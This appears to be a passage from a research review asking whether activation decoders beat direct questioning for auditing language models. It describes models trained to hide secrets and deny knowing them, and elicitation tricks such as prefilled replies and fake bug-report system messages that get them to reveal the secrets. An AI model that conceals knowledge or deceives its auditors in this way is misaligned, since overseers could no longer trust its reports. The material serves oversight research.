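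In some cases, the decoder never has the subject's habit of denial. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (2026) describes a setup in which the decoder and the subject are the same chat model with different adapters. The decoder doesn't inherit a denial that researchers trained into the subject's adapter, but it does start with the habit if it is in the shared weights, as with a censored model.

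Fine-tuning on self-report labels would teach the decoder to refuse again unless the researchers filtered out the refusals. Removing refusals would not correct the false answers. In the original example, a decoder that stopped refusing could gain at most 200 right answers, one for each refused context, for a total of 900. It might guess in those contexts, since it would have learned only that it should answer.

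Whether this counts as reading activations depends on where the answer comes from. Asked what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989, a decoder without the habit could answer from its own weights and use the activations only to identify the topic. It would then be a more candid copy of the subject, which could be useful but would reveal little about the subject's state. A decoder built from the original model can't use its weights to tell which secret word the subject is keeping, so it needs the activations, or at least the text it can recover from them.

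A fair comparison would fine-tune another copy of the subject model in the same way and give it the text. Casademunt and colleagues include honesty fine-tuning, which requires no decoder, among their methods for getting truthful answers from censored models. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) finds that on some tasks a decoder's descriptions add nothing beyond the input text.

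### Information the subject does not use

The subject computed the activations, so a decoder can't get any information from them that the subject lacked. But the subject may not use all the information in its activations when it replies. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inside-Out* on three open models with about 1,700 factual questions, such as who a person's spouse is. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct answer if it was missing. They then compared how well external and internal methods ranked correct answers above incorrect ones. The external methods used only the probabilities that the model gave to its outputs, including the probability that it would call a proposed answer true. The internal method was a linear classifier that read the model's activations on each question and answer.

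The internal method ranked answers more accurately in all three models, by a relative margin that averaged 40% and ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 tries, so a majority vote could never have found it.

The result from Gekhman and colleagues is good evidence that activations can contain more than replies reveal, but it doesn't show that a decoder trained on self-report labels would learn to report the extra information. They trained their classifier on labels that marked each answer as correct or incorrect against a reference. With self-report labels, the loss rewards a decoder for using hidden information only where this helps predict the subject's reply. The classifier was also given the correct answer and only had to recognise it,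 while a decoder has to produce the answer itself. Access to activations is therefore of little use without better labels or successful transfer from honest contexts.

### What carries over to decoders

Weak-to-strong generalisation works partly because small models' mistakes are hard for large models to copy. Burns and colleagues found that larger students reproduced their supervisor's errors less often than smaller students did. Imitation should be much easier for a decoder that begins as a copy of the subject. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case of easy imitation by adding the supervisor's answer to each prompt, so that the student only had to repeat it. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. In another test, the supervisor used a subset of the student's own features, and the student again gained little. These two tests are probably better guides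 to a decoder trained on self-reports than the main results are.

A student can still improve on a teacher of equal ability. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a student and a teacher that use the same form of linear regression. The student can beat the teacher when it has an intermediate number of labels, enough to learn from but not so many that it inherits the teacher's noise. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) likewise warns against training a student for too long on weak labels. But the teacher's errors in the regression model come from noisy and limited data, so the result gives little reason to expect improvement when a subject consistently misreports one topic. Self-report labels are also easy to collect, which would tempt researchers to use more of them than is good for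 the decoder.

The probe results apply only partly to decoders. They make it plausible that a model's middle layers often still represent the truth when the model says something false, and a decoder can read those layers too. But a linear probe can only draw one boundary through the activations of one layer, while a decoder can combine several layers and compute what the subject would say. The decoder therefore has more ways to fit honest answers without reading the truth.

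The activations may also come from a different moment. Mallen and colleagues read them as the model was about to answer the question they were studying, whereas researchers often record a decoder's activations during a conversation in which nobody asked the subject that question. Those activations may not contain the subject's upcoming answer, in which case the decoder can't simply read it out. But a decoder that started as a copy of the subject could still work out the answer itself.

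Averaging is also harder with open-ended questions than with yes/no questions, where the most likely answer is easy to find. If the question is "What is the assistant's goal?", the subject can express the same true answer in dozens of ways, and a stock denial may be the most likely single wording even if most of the probability is on true answers. Low-temperature sampling would then favour the denial. To find the most likely answer, a user would have to sample many answers from the decoder and group them by meaning, which removes the saving in compute over asking the subject repeatedly.

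## Decoders compared with direct questioning

A decoder is worth training only if it beats direct questioning. Few published evaluations make that comparison in a simple form. Some compare the decoder with an outside model that reads the conversation. Others question the subject model, but only after training it to keep a secret, so the result depends on how skilfully the researchers ask.

### The hidden persona test

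Pan and colleagues used a system prompt to tell Llama-3-8B-Instruct to pretend to be a particular person or character, then gave it five unrelated instructions from a public dataset. The decoder received activations from the user's messages only. In the easy version, the 25 possible personas ranged from Mickey Mouse to Julius Caesar, and the decoder had to say who the assistant was playing. In the hard version, all 25 were scientists, and the decoder had to name the assistant's most famous discovery. GPT-4 then matched the decoder's answers to a name on the list. For comparison, GPT-4 also picked a name from the dialogue without the system prompt.

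The decoder scored 18.7 percentage points higher on the hard list and 2.7 points higher on the easy one. In one dialogue, Llama was playing Claude Shannon and hinted that it was a codebreaker, which fits Alan Turing equally well. GPT-4 could not tell the two apart, but the decoder's answers were more specific to Shannon.

The size of this advantage is uncertain. On a list of 25 personas, each one counts for four percentage points, and the gap on the easy list is smaller than that. When Pan and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller Google model, the pattern reversed. The decoder led by 14 points on the easy list (90% to 76%) and by four on the hard one (80% to 76%).

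The test is good evidence that activations over the user's messages carry information about the persona. But GPT-4 never saw the sentence that named the persona, while Llama had it in context and had no instruction to hide it. Llama would probably have scored close to 100% if the researchers had asked it which persona it was playing. The result is relevant to the unusual case of an auditor who has activations and a transcript but can't ask the model another question.

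### Models trained to conceal

Direct questioning has a more serious problem when the subject model won't answer. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* describes three families of models built for this situation, and Karvonen and colleagues tested their Activation Oracles on all three. Each family is trained on examples that require the model to use a secret and examples in which it refuses to reveal the secret.

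- The Taboo models, based on Gemma 2 9B, give hints about a secret word. They trained on 300 conversations of hints and guesses and 150 refusals. The word itself never appears in the data.
- The user-gender models, also based on Gemma 2 9B, trained on 500 first-person questions with answers that fit either a woman or a man. Asked about daily iron intake, the female version recommends 18 mg and the male version 8 mg. Asked for the user's gender, both reply that they can't determine it.
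- The hidden-constraint model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, receives a question along with a second instruction in Base64, a code that rewrites text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. If the second instruction is "Frame your answer as people talking", the model explains quantum computing as a dialogue between Alice and Bob. About 43,000 examples teach it to follow such instructions and 5,000 teach it not to reveal them.

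Every question about these secrets is a conflict item. The models do have the knowledge, since they score about as well on tasks that require the secret as an ordinary model with the secret in its prompt.

Direct questioning fails on these models by design. The researchers pressed them with prompts such as a demand for the secret word in a fake system message about a bug report. A small auditor model then read each reply and guessed the secret. It guessed the Taboo word correctly 1.1% of the time and the user's gender 50.5% of the time, which is chance level.

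### The Activation Oracle results

Karvonen and colleagues recorded activations while the subject model processed a prompt of this kind, such as "What gender do you have on file for me?", and then asked the oracle a single question. They took the scores for competing methods from the earlier paper. White-box methods read the model's internals. The logit lens, for example, converts a middle layer's activations directly into likely next words. Black-box methods use only text.

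| Method | Taboo word | Hidden constraint | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 1.1% | 13.4% | 50.5% |
| Best earlier white-box method | 4.1% | 52.2% | 87.0% |
| Activation Oracle | 21% | 59% | 97% |
| Starting the assistant's reply for it | 4.3% | 95.9% | 95.5% |
| Starting the user's next message for it | 7.2% | 96.8% | 97.7% |

The figures for the hidden constraint are GPT-4's ratings of how similar the auditor's best guess out of five was to the true instruction.

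The oracle beat every earlier white-box method and far outperformed direct questioning. The comparison with the white-box methods is only approximate. Their scores depend on a small auditor model that had to interpret lists of words or features, whereas the oracle answered in plain language. The auditor had about four billion parameters for Taboo and gender and eight billion for the hidden constraint. The published Taboo baselines also average three secret words, while Karvonen and colleagues describe a set of 20 Taboo models. The hidden-constraint result is weaker evidence because the encoded instruction is in the prompt, so the oracle might recover it by text inversion and decode it without reading anything the subject had worked out. The oracle could not recover the Taboo word or the user's gender this way, because they are only in the subject's weights, like the invented biographies in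 a test called PersonaQA.

An accuracy of 21% also means that about four in five of the oracle's Taboo answers were wrong. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the oracle often guesses when it has little information, because its training did not teach it to express uncertainty. Users can recognize a refusal as a failure, but they can't tell from a single answer whether the word is wrong. Sampling several answers and checking whether they agree helps. In Bauer and colleagues' version of the Taboo task, an oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When they kept only the 19.4% of cases in which at least eight of ten samples agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%.

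### Prefilling as a form of asking

The last two rows of the table use prefilling, in which the researcher writes the opening of the model's reply, for example "My secret is:". The model then supplies the rest, because a language model continues whatever text it receives. Without prefilling, a model trained to refuse would begin its reply with a refusal.

In one variant, the model continues the user's side of the conversation. In the version that worked best for gender, the assistant first declines to guess, and the user's next message begins "For your information, I am:". The idea is that secrecy training mainly affects what the model writes as the assistant and may not apply when it writes as the user.

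Prefilling beat the oracle by almost 38 points on the hidden constraint and matched it on gender. The oracle was ahead only on Taboo. Karvonen and colleagues report that the oracle matched or exceeded the best black-box method on two of the three tasks. In its summary of the research, Anthropic also names the hidden constraint as the exception, because black-box prompting can get the subject model to reveal it.

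A fair test of whether a decoder adds something to the subject's words should include prefilling, which requires no activations and no extra training. Without it, the decoder is compared only with the answers of a model that researchers have trained to withhold the information. Some might not count prefilling as asking, because it forces the model to begin a confession that it would not have begun by itself, but the opening words don't contain the answer, which is still the subject's own text. Although the model could invent an ending, endings that are right more than 95% of the time are clearly not inventions.

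Prefilling needs some tuning. On a validation set for the gender models, ten openings had success rates from 45% to 88%, and the researchers used the best one. An auditor who did not already know the answers could not have known which was best. The choice mattered little for the hidden constraint, where all ten openings scored at least 98%. The oracle had a similar but smaller advantage, because Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each task and kept the one that did better on validation prompts.

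The oracle's lead on Taboo may also be due more to how the Taboo models were built than to the limits of direct questioning. With a prefilled opening, these models rarely refused, but they usually gave a wrong word, such as "secret". The researchers suspect that training had suppressed the English word itself. Asking for the word in another language did not work by itself, but the success rate rose sharply when they combined it with prefilling.

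An even simpler approach is to ask a Taboo model for a hint. From a single reply to such a prompt, the small auditor guessed the word 42% of the time, twice the oracle's rate on prompts that demanded the word. Adding words from the logit lens raised this to 84%, compared with 4.1% when the model was refusing. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* suggests this is because a model can refuse without representing the secret at that moment. If so, a refusal may be the worst time to record activations for a decoder, and researchers should record them while the subject is using its secret.

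A self-report label depends on how researchers obtained the report. On questions about gender, a decoder trained on plain replies would learn almost entirely from denials. Prefilled replies would provide much better labels, about 98% of them correct, but researchers who could already get those replies would have less need of a decoder.

### The misalignment audit

In a fourth test, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B-IT to give bad advice on one of three topics: finance, medicine or extreme sports. They mixed in an equal amount of ordinary chat data. The auditor, an agent based on GPT-5, had to work out what the fine-tuning had changed. It could talk to both the original and the fine-tuned model.

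The researchers gave the original and fine-tuned models an innocuous request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and asked the oracle to describe the difference. The agent received ten of these descriptions. With Activation Difference Lens, the competing white-box method, the agent received other readings of the same differences and text the model produced when researchers pushed its activations in the direction of those differences. Tuning the strength of the push takes about 100 trial outputs, while the oracle used one fixed question.

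Both methods scored about 2 out of 5, slightly better than an agent that could only talk to the models. A score of 2 means the agent identified the rough topic of the fine-tuning. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this was effectively the maximum, because only one of the six models behaved badly outside its topic. That seems a little generous, because an agent earns a 3 by naming the topic and hinting that something is off about it. An agent that knew the topic was finance could have asked for financial advice and noticed that the advice was risky.

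Here the oracle helps the agent decide what to ask about. This may be a more realistic use than replacing questions altogether, since an auditor who knows nothing about a model could ask many questions about the wrong topics. *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of models with hidden behaviours, similarly gives its auditing agent an oracle's descriptions of the subject's activations on 50 prompts, in addition to the agent's usual tools.

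### Subjects with nothing to hide

Decoders have a smaller advantage, if any, when the subject has not learned to conceal anything. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for a detailed description of the film *Her* and found three errors among 14 details. The oracle flagged three statements as doubtful, two of which were errors. Asking Qwen follow-up questions about its own accuracy worked about as well. The researchers call this single example anecdotal. They also found that simple prompting detects hallucinations well in practice, and they decided not to make hallucination detection a main test.

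Bauer and colleagues report a result that is more favourable to decoders. Their question was why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack, meaning to abandon its current line of reasoning. As a baseline, they put the same question to Qwen3-8B itself, with the full text in context. The oracle's score depended on how many tokens' activations it received:

| Activations given to the oracle | Oracle's score out of 5 | Compared with Qwen reading the text |
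|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 1.26 | Worse |
| About 20 tokens | Between 1.26 and 2.10 | About equal |
| Last 50 tokens | 2.10 | Better |

This is close to the comparison needed to address the circularity problem, because the model that answers the question is also the subject, and nobody trained it to hide its reasons. It shows that an oracle can look much weaker than it is when given too few activations. However, 2.10 out of 5 is a poor score, so the oracle beat a weak baseline. The earlier finding that an oracle's correct answers about backtracking mostly restated nearby keywords is another reason for caution.

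The oracle had also practised answering questions about a model's state, and the baseline had not. Bauer and colleagues once trained a version that received the preceding text instead of the activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They ran this check early in the project and do not consider it strong evidence. If the result held up, it would mean that the gain came from practice at answering such questions, and the same practice could improve direct questioning.

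Even when the oracle explains backtracking correctly, it may have worked out the explanation itself rather than read it from the subject's activations. Anthropic gives the example of a subject that has noticed several things about a user without concluding that the user is Irish. A decoder trained to predict demographics could draw that conclusion from the clues and report a belief the subject doesn't have. Direct questioning has a similar problem because a question can prompt the subject to draw a conclusion it had not already drawn.

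### Where the gains appear

In these experiments, decoders clearly beat direct questions only when researchers had trained the subject model not to reveal a secret, and prefilling removed that advantage for two of the three secrets. Two possible exceptions are backtracking and a decoder of user attributes that was trained on the subject model's behaviour and also did better than direct questions.

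The oracle reported facts that the subject denied in the secret-keeping tests, but this does not rebut the charge of circularity, because the oracle did not learn from those denials. Karvonen and colleagues trained it on the original model's activations, before anyone had taught the subject to keep a secret, and its labels came from text, existing datasets and o1-preview. A version trained only on questions and answers written by o1-preview reached 91% on gender with the best learning rate, but only 65% with the second best. Independent labels can therefore be enough for a decoder to recover a fact that the subject denies, at least when the fact is simple.

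Circular labels could be tested directly by training a decoder on the gender model's own answers to plain questions, then asking the decoder for the user's gender. If the argument from the training loss is right, the decoder would learn to answer that it can't determine the gender, even though a decoder trained on other labels can read it from the same activations.

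## Whether the gains come from the activations

A decoder can give a correct answer without reading it from the activations. It may recover the input text and infer the answer from that, which is called text inversion. It may already have the answer in its weights, because it is a capable language model. Or its training may have weakened a tendency to refuse that it shares with the subject, so that it gives a fact the subject would not. Researchers could get any of these answers by giving the text to a suitable language model, without recording activations. A decoder that outperforms direct questioning in one of these ways is therefore poor evidence that activations can be used to correct a subject's answers about itself.

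### Answering from the text alone

The most thorough test of text inversion is in Li and colleagues' *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They took factual questions from earlier decoder evaluations, such as which currency a country uses. The subject, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, processed a text that mentioned the country, and a decoder trained on the LatentQA data then answered the question from the subject's activations. For comparison, they gave an ordinary copy of Llama the same text and question in words.

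The decoder and text-only questioning were both right 64% of the time on average. With Ministral-8B, a model from the French company Mistral, text-only questioning scored 68% and the decoder 61%. The decoder's scores are averages over 15 layers of the subject, but the averaging does not hide a much better score at the right layer. At layer 15, where Pan and colleagues read their activations, the decoder's average for Llama was 61%.

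Li and colleagues then tested whether the activations retain enough of the text to explain the decoder's score. They trained another copy of Llama on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its layer-15 activations. An ordinary copy of Llama, with no access to activations, answered the questions from these reconstructions.

| Question | Decoder reading activations | Llama reading the original text | Llama reading the reconstructed text |
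|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| A food's country | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| An athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| An athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| A product's company | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| A star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Answers from the reconstructed text matched or beat the decoder on four of the six kinds of question. The reconstructed text also worked as well as the original, so the activations had lost almost nothing that mattered for these questions. The results therefore don't establish whether the decoder works by text inversion or by something deeper. The decoder had a statistically significant lead on the two kinds of question about athletes, but part of that lead may come from the scoring, which only counted answers that appeared in the first 20 tokens. The decoder had learned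 to answer briefly, while an ordinary chat model often takes longer to reach the answer.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) turns the same two steps into a decoding method. One model reconstructs a text from the activation without seeing the question, and a separate model answers from that text alone. The user can then check what the answer is based on, which is impossible when a single model does both steps internally.

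Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, states the general principle that a reader of activations can outperform a reader of the transcript only on claims that the transcript does not settle. Once the text has named a country, a reader of the transcript can name its currency from general knowledge, so the decoder had little to add.

Harder questions do not guarantee an advantage either. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied unexpected behaviour in ordinary user conversations. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the investigators renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". An AI agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the original transcript and estimated the probability that such an edit would change the behaviour.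 Letting it query an Activation Oracle up to five times did not improve its predictions for either of the two subjects tested. The oracle's answers influenced the agent, but the misleading ones cancelled out the useful ones. The activations from the original prompt may not contain the answer to a question about what would happen under a different prompt.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, report a more favourable comparison. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, the period a passage of prose dates from, or the native language of an essay's author. They phrased each question 32 ways. For almost every phrasing, Qwen was more accurate when it read an autoencoder's descriptions of its activations than when it read the document itself.

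Text inversion alone can't explain this, because a reconstruction of the document should not be more useful than the document itself. But the autoencoder's training began with descriptions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote after reading similar text, so it may have learned from Sonnet which features of a text are worth mentioning. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the documents alone, so a good enough reader could find the clues in the text. To find out how much the activations contributed, researchers could train a copy of Qwen to write the same descriptions from the text.

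### Invented people

Questions about invented people remove most of these shortcuts. Li and colleagues fine-tuned subject models on biographies of invented people and interviews with them. Each person has a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. The researchers gave the subject model a prompt containing a person's name and asked the decoder about that person's attributes. The dataset, PersonaQA, has three versions.

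In the basic version, the attributes fit the name. The decoder named the right country for 72% of people, but a copy of Llama not trained on the biographies scored 36% by guessing from the name. In PersonaQA-Shuffled, the researchers reassigned the attributes at random, and the decoder's accuracy on countries fell to 3%. Its answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the subject had learned, so it was inferring them from the name. In PersonaQA-Fantasy, the attributes are invented as well as the people, and the decoder scored zero on all six attributes, although the subject had learned them.

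Perhaps the decoder could not name foods and countries it had never encountered. Li and colleagues therefore trained it on a larger set of fantasy biographies, with at most ten possible answers for each attribute, before teaching it to read activations. Its accuracy on people held out from its training rose to 15–33%, depending on the attribute. A linear probe scored 18–38%, so the activations may not have held these facts in an easily readable form.

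The reverse experiment is more worrying for an auditor. The researchers paired a subject that had never been trained on the fantasy biographies with a decoder that had. A decoder that reported only the subject's knowledge should have scored zero, but this one scored between 12% and 45%. Some of that could be luck, since guessing among ten equally common answers is right 10% of the time, but the 45%, for favourite food, is much harder to explain by guessing. The decoder was attributing to the subject facts that only the decoder had learned.

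Karvonen and colleagues responded to the PersonaQA results by testing their Activation Oracles on a new version of the dataset. The new version has 100 invented people with shuffled attributes, and 500 biographies and interviews for each. The subject's input was only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva", and the oracle had to name, for example, her favourite food. The oracle had trained on activations from the original model, so its training data did not include these people. Its accuracy was about 14% for the open models, compared with about 5% for the same models without oracle training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it was 35%.

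These scores are consistent with the zeros on PersonaQA-Fantasy, because the shuffled version uses real foods and sports that the oracle can name. They suggest that broader training helps a decoder read facts that exist only in the subject's weights, because the text contains only a name and the shuffling makes the name useless as a clue.

Karvonen and colleagues add several caveats. Nobody knows what score a perfect reader would get, because the dataset has too few examples of each attribute to train a probe. On the related dataset where Li and colleagues could train one, the probe averaged only about 25%. The subjects' own knowledge was also fragile, since they answered open questions correctly more than 80% of the time but yes/no questions only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. For the Llama and Qwen models, the oracle did better than the subject itself on yes/no questions, but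 an auditor would have learned far more by asking the subject an open question than by using the oracle.

The 5% baseline may also be too low. A trained oracle could gain a few points by guessing common foods and sports in the expected format, which an untrained model might not do. A stricter baseline would be the trained oracle's accuracy on the original model's activations for the same names, since any correct answers there would be guesses.

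### Identical words with different activations

Researchers can also control for text inversion by keeping the words the same and changing only the subject's state. A decoder that only recovers the words should give the same answer each time.

In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli and colleagues tested an activation oracle on 25 pairs of problems. One problem in each pair was complete, and the other lacked a necessary fact, such as the length and width of a swimming pool. As Qwen3-32B worked through them, it wrote phrases that fit either version, like "That means we only need to". The researchers collected 54 of these phrases and recorded the activations over each one in both versions. The oracle gave both versions the same classification for 53 of the 54 phrases. It never identified the missing fact, and it reported missing information 59% of the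 time when the problem was complete.

Text inversion would produce this result. But the subject model may not have noticed that anything was missing, and then its activations would not contain the answer either. Bauer and colleagues, who adapted the task for their test suite, describe its questions as ones where the model does not recognise the gap.

In a second control, Jakkli and colleagues had the subject answer arithmetic problems immediately, and the oracle had to predict each number before the subject wrote it. The oracle kept predicting 10 and 12 for problems whose true answers included 138 and −8,369. It could get the answer from the problem's text only by doing the calculation, and it apparently neither did that nor read a result from the activations.

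Holding the text constant gave a very different result when models were trained to conceal a word. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three versions of each of four open models to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. The three versions of a model received the same prompts, which contained none of these words. On these prompts, the autoencoder's descriptions named the version's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions and another version's word at no more than 2.8%.

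The difference must come from the activations. Text inversion can't explain it because the text was the same for all three versions, and the autoencoder's own knowledge can't because the researchers used the same autoencoder each time and had not trained it on the fine-tuned versions. This is strong evidence that a decoder can read activations, though it concerns autoencoders, which are trained differently from Activation Oracles. Fine-tuning a model around one word may also leave an unusually strong trace, and a fact the model has merely failed to detect would be much harder to find.

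Activation Oracles do respond to the subject's state in some settings. Jakkli and colleagues pushed the subject's activations toward the concept of a pirate, so slightly that a language model reading the subject's text found nothing unusual, but the oracle detected the change. Bauer and colleagues' test suite includes a measure based on identical tokens from different contexts, and their revised training recipe substantially improved the score on it. The 53 matching pairs are therefore a result about the oracles that Jakkli and colleagues tested, and later oracles may do better.

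### Loosened refusals

Censored models seem an ideal use for a decoder, which might read in their activations the facts they refuse to state. Jakkli and colleagues tried this with Qwen3 models on the Tiananmen Square protests, the persecution of Falun Gong practitioners and the detention of Uyghurs. They ran the oracle both with and without the subject model's activations.

The oracle revealed censored facts more readily without the activations. It began as a copy of Qwen, so it already had the facts in its weights, and its training on varied questions seems to have weakened the censorship. Jakkli and colleagues also gave the transcript to an ordinary copy of Qwen and asked what the model was withholding. This copy's answers were about as good as the oracle's, and more detailed on the Uyghurs and Falun Gong.

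The oracle named facts that the subject had refused to give, and it distinguished censored topics from ordinary ones every time. But the topic is easy to recognise from the text, and the oracle could supply the rest from its own knowledge. An auditor who ran the oracle only with activations could easily have counted these results as a success. Three topics are too few to measure how often this happens, but they show why Jakkli and colleagues want a run without activations to become a standard check.

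The secret-keeping tests avoid this problem, because the oracle there started from a model that had never learned the secret.

### Why a low score can mislead

Some failures reflect the scoring method more than the decoder. Bauer and colleagues attribute much of the near-chance performance on sycophancy to the bias of Qwen-based oracles toward "No". On their version of the task, the original oracle had an accuracy of only 0.50 but an AUROC of 0.83. AUROC depends on how the oracle ranks the items, regardless of its final answers. For example, an oracle that assigns "Yes" a probability of 0.4 whenever the subject is being sycophantic and 0.1 otherwise will always answer "No". Its accuracy on a balanced test will be 50%, but its AUROC will be 1.

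This argument applies to only part of the negative evidence. Jakkli and colleagues also reported an AUROC of just 0.60 for sycophancy when the oracle received activations from the subject's full reply. A constant bias toward "No" would not lower that figure. However, they used only 20 prompts. If each prompt counts once, the standard error is about 0.13, so the true value could be considerably higher. The arithmetic test did not use yes/no questions. In the missing-information test, the oracle was biased toward reporting a problem, although its probabilities could have differed between paired phrases without changing the classification.

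A decoder can also learn not to report something it has read. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, by Bersia and Gaintseva, found that oracles trained on a subject model with a secret word were much worse at naming that word than an oracle trained on the unmodified model. The researchers later built subjects that concealed both "leaf" and "moon". Oracles trained on a "leaf" subject gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and oracles trained on a "moon" subject did the reverse. Both kinds of oracle read the same subjects, so the low probability each gave to its own word had to come from its training.

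A likely explanation is that the secret word left a trace in all the training activations but had nothing to do with the training answers. The loss would then reward the oracle for ignoring that trace. This would be a problem for the natural plan of training a decoder on the suspect model. The failing oracles were often confident in a wrong word, so users could not have relied on low confidence as a warning. The effect was smaller when the subjects had learned to refuse outright. The experiments covered only five words and one base model.

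A low score therefore doesn't show that the activations lack the information. Researchers should try a probe before concluding that the information is absent.

### A worked test with 200 conflict items

The following test is an illustration with invented numbers. Researchers teach two copies of a model, A and B, different answers to the same 200 questions and train both to deny knowing the answers. Each answer is one of 20 equally common options, so guessing is right 5% of the time. Both copies receive the same conversation with each question, and it may contain clues to A's answer.

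The researchers compare five methods by how often each gives A's answer:

- The decoder receives A's activations over the conversation, along with the question.
- A text-only model starts from the same weights as the decoder and trains on the same questions and labels, but it receives the conversation in words.
- The decoder runs again with the activations removed, so that it has only the question.
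- The decoder runs with swapped activations, which come from B as it processes the same conversation.
- The researchers put a battery of 32 direct questions to A, including some with prefilled replies, and use the phrasing that worked best on a separate set of items.

| Decoder | Text-only model | Activations removed | Activations swapped | Direct questions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
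| 30% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | The decoder reads A's activations and adds something that asking does not |
| 30% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 30% | The decoder reads A's activations, but asking works as well |
| 30% | 30% | 5% | 30% | 5% | Text inversion: the conversation contains clues |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 5% | The decoder's own knowledge, perhaps with loosened refusals |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | The decoder cannot read the answer, has learned not to report it, or has nothing to read |

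In the two rows where the decoder reads A's activations, the swap should lower the score and make the decoder give B's answers about 30% of the time. Getting B's answers would be better evidence than the drop after removing the activations, because a decoder that has never trained without activations might perform badly just because the input is unfamiliar.

The swap has to keep the conversation the same. If the replacement activations came from an unrelated conversation, a decoder that relied on text inversion would also change its answers, and so would appear to read the subject's state. An experiment by Denamganaï shows how much easier it is to detect a different conversation than a single false claim. It used the part of a natural language autoencoder that rebuilds activations to judge which of two descriptions fitted an activation better. This method picked the true description over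 descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but over a fluent description with one false claim only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points.

The text-only model's starting weights also matter. If it started as a copy of A, it would have A's answers in its weights and would compute much the same activations when reading the conversation. If it then matched the decoder, we still wouldn't know whether the decoder reads activations, but we would know that an auditor could do equally well by fine-tuning A to answer. Bauer and colleagues make a similar point about their early text-only baseline. If such a model matched the oracle on every task, they would no longer consider the oracle more useful for monitoring, though it could still help researchers find out what a particular activation contains.

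The researchers should choose items because they trained A to deny the answers, not because A answered wrongly when asked. If they kept only the items A got wrong, asking A directly would automatically score zero, and almost any decoder would look better by comparison.

With 200 items, a score of 30% has a standard error of

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 200) ≈ 0.032

or about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from roughly 24% to 36%. The gap between 30% and 5% is therefore clear, but a gap between 30% and 25% could easily be noise.

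Comparing the methods item by item gives a more precise estimate of the decoder's advantage. Suppose that, out of 200 items, the decoder gets 60 right and the text-only model gets 40, with 30 in common. The decoder alone is then right on 30 items, and the text-only model alone on 10. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3.1 points, compared with 4.3 if the researchers had used separate items for each method. The decoder would have a real advantage, but its answers to the 30 items that both got right, half of its correct answers, might still come from the text.

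If the researchers choose the best of 32 phrasings on the same 200 items they use for scoring, they bias the comparison in favour of direct questioning. If every phrasing had a true accuracy of 30% and their errors were independent, the best would score about 37% by chance. The researchers therefore choose the phrasing on separate items.

The decoder's wrong answers are worth recording too. If it scores 5% and names other answers from the list, it is probably guessing. If it usually repeats A's denial, it is imitating A, and the researchers should check whether the denial came from its training labels or from the weights it started with.

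## Labels taken from the subject model's behaviour

Researchers can often work out what a model has assumed without asking it. If a user asks where to renew a driving licence and the model replies with the address of an office in Tokyo, it has evidently assumed that the user lives in Japan. An observer can then write the training answer "The assistant thinks the user lives in Japan", which is a behaviour label because the subject model never said this.

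Behaviour labels are attractive partly because models describe their own behaviour badly, even when nobody has trained them to keep a secret. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how 12 models behaved in nine evaluations and asked the models to predict the results. One evaluation recorded how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0% for every academic subject, although its actual rate varied between subjects. Across all the evaluations, the correlation between predicted and measured rates averaged 0.04. It rose to 0.16 when the models were asked about capable AI agents in general. A decoder trained on such self-reports would learn very little about the particular model that gave them.

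Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models, each on records of its own behaviour. The models learned to make some narrow predictions about themselves, but the training changed the behaviour they were predicting, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. A decoder avoids this problem because training it does not change the subject model.

### Revealed beliefs

The research organisation Transluce has published the most detailed study of behaviour labels for decoders. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, studied what two Llama-3.1 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, assume about their users. (This is a separate work from the 2026 oracle for Qwen3.6-27B.) They call the assumption that a model's replies imply its "revealed belief". They built their training data in six steps:

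1. They listed 80 user attributes, such as marital status and exercise frequency, with between 3 and 20 possible values each.
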